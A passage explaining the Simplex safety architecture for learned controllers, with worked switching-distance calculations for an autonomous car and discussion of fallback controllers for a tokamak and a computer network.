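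The Simplex design replaces the whole controller instead of a single action. It has a monitor, a switching rule and a fallback controller simple enough to verify. The monitor must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover. Waymo's trajectory check resembles a shield or a Simplex monitor, depending on what the car does after the check rejects a path.

For example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, with emergency braking as the fallback. The monitor runs every 0.1 seconds and the brakes need 0.3 seconds to take hold. In the worst case, the policy accelerates the car at 2 m/s² for those 0.4 seconds. The car covers 6.2 m, reaches 15.8 m/s and needs another 20.8 m to stop.

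| What the switching rule allows for | Distance at which it must switch |
|---|---|
| Braking at 6 m/s² | 18.8 m |
| The same, plus the 0.4-second delay | 27.0 m |
| The same delay, but braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road | 37.4 m |
| The wet road, plus a 2 m error in measured distance | 39.4 m |

If the designer forgot the delay and set the rule to 18.8 m, the car would hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s, even on a dry road. The safest rule interrupts the policy at 39 m, more than twice that distance, but a car that brakes for everything within 39 m would hardly move in city traffic. A better monitor would estimate the road's grip and adjust the distance.

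If the monitor returns control to the policy as soon as the distance is acceptable, the policy may accelerate and immediately trigger the fallback again. Designers therefore usually require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away.

Simplex suits learned policies because the safety proof can rest on a simpler fallback controller instead of the policy. Nobody can yet verify a driving network with millions of parameters, but an emergency braking controller has few enough variables to verify with reachability analysis or a barrier function. As with Waymo's trajectory check, the safety argument is weaker if the monitor shares the policy's perception errors, so a monitor with its own radar would provide stronger evidence than one that rechecks the same object list.

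A fallback controller should work whatever the policy does, so testers can test it directly by replacing the policy with one designed to choose bad actions and counting how often the fallback recovers. This produces hundreds of takeovers quickly, whereas a good policy might take months to cause that many.

### What the fallback is for a car, a plasma and a network

| System | Possible fallback | Time available | Harm the fallback can cause |
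|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Brake to a stop or pull over | Often seconds | A crash from behind, or a car stopped in a dangerous place |
| Tokamak | Conventional control, then a ramp-down | Less than a millisecond for a fast vertical drift | A disruption during the hand-over or the ramp-down |
| Computer network | Fixed playbook or human analyst | Often minutes | Lost work if it isolates machines, a spreading attack if it does not |

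A car has the best fallback, which is to stop, because a stationary car is usually safe. From 15 m/s it can stop in 2.5 seconds. But stopping is unsafe in some places, such as a motorway lane, a level crossing or the path of a fire engine, and there the fallback has to steer the car somewhere else first. To do that, it needs to perceive its surroundings and predict traffic, so it is no longer simple.

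If the controller cuts power to the coils, the plasma loses its position and disrupts, so a conventional controller has to regain control of the plasma and then either hold it or ramp it down. Suppose that this conventional controller can recover from a vertical displacement of up to 3 cm, and that the monitor switches to it at 1 cm. At TCV's growth rate of 1,400 per second, the displacement triples in ln 3/1,400 seconds, or 0.8 ms, which leaves about eight control cycles for the entire hand-over.

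The conventional controller must also be ready to take over. If it is a PID controller, its integral term keeps accumulating error while the policy controls the plasma. Unless engineers reset or limit that term, the controller's first command could push the plasma the wrong way. The published tests do not show whether a conventional controller can recover a plasma that has drifted under a policy's control. Experimenters could test this by deliberately letting the plasma drift before switching controllers, which would be safest on a small tokamak that can withstand disruptions.

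A network has no neutral action. In the Swedish cyber-range test, powering off an office computer was penalised more than two thirds as heavily as losing it to the attacker. Doing nothing is the right fallback if the policy is reacting to false alarms but the wrong one during a real attack, and the monitor cannot reliably distinguish the two. Handing control to a person is more promising, because people did well in that test, but someone has to be available at night.

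An intruder can also exploit the fallback. If the monitor isolates machines whenever the policy behaves strangely, the intruder only has to provoke strange behaviour to shut down the network. The owner can limit this by choosing a separate fallback for each machine, such as a short block for an office laptop and extra logging for a payroll server.
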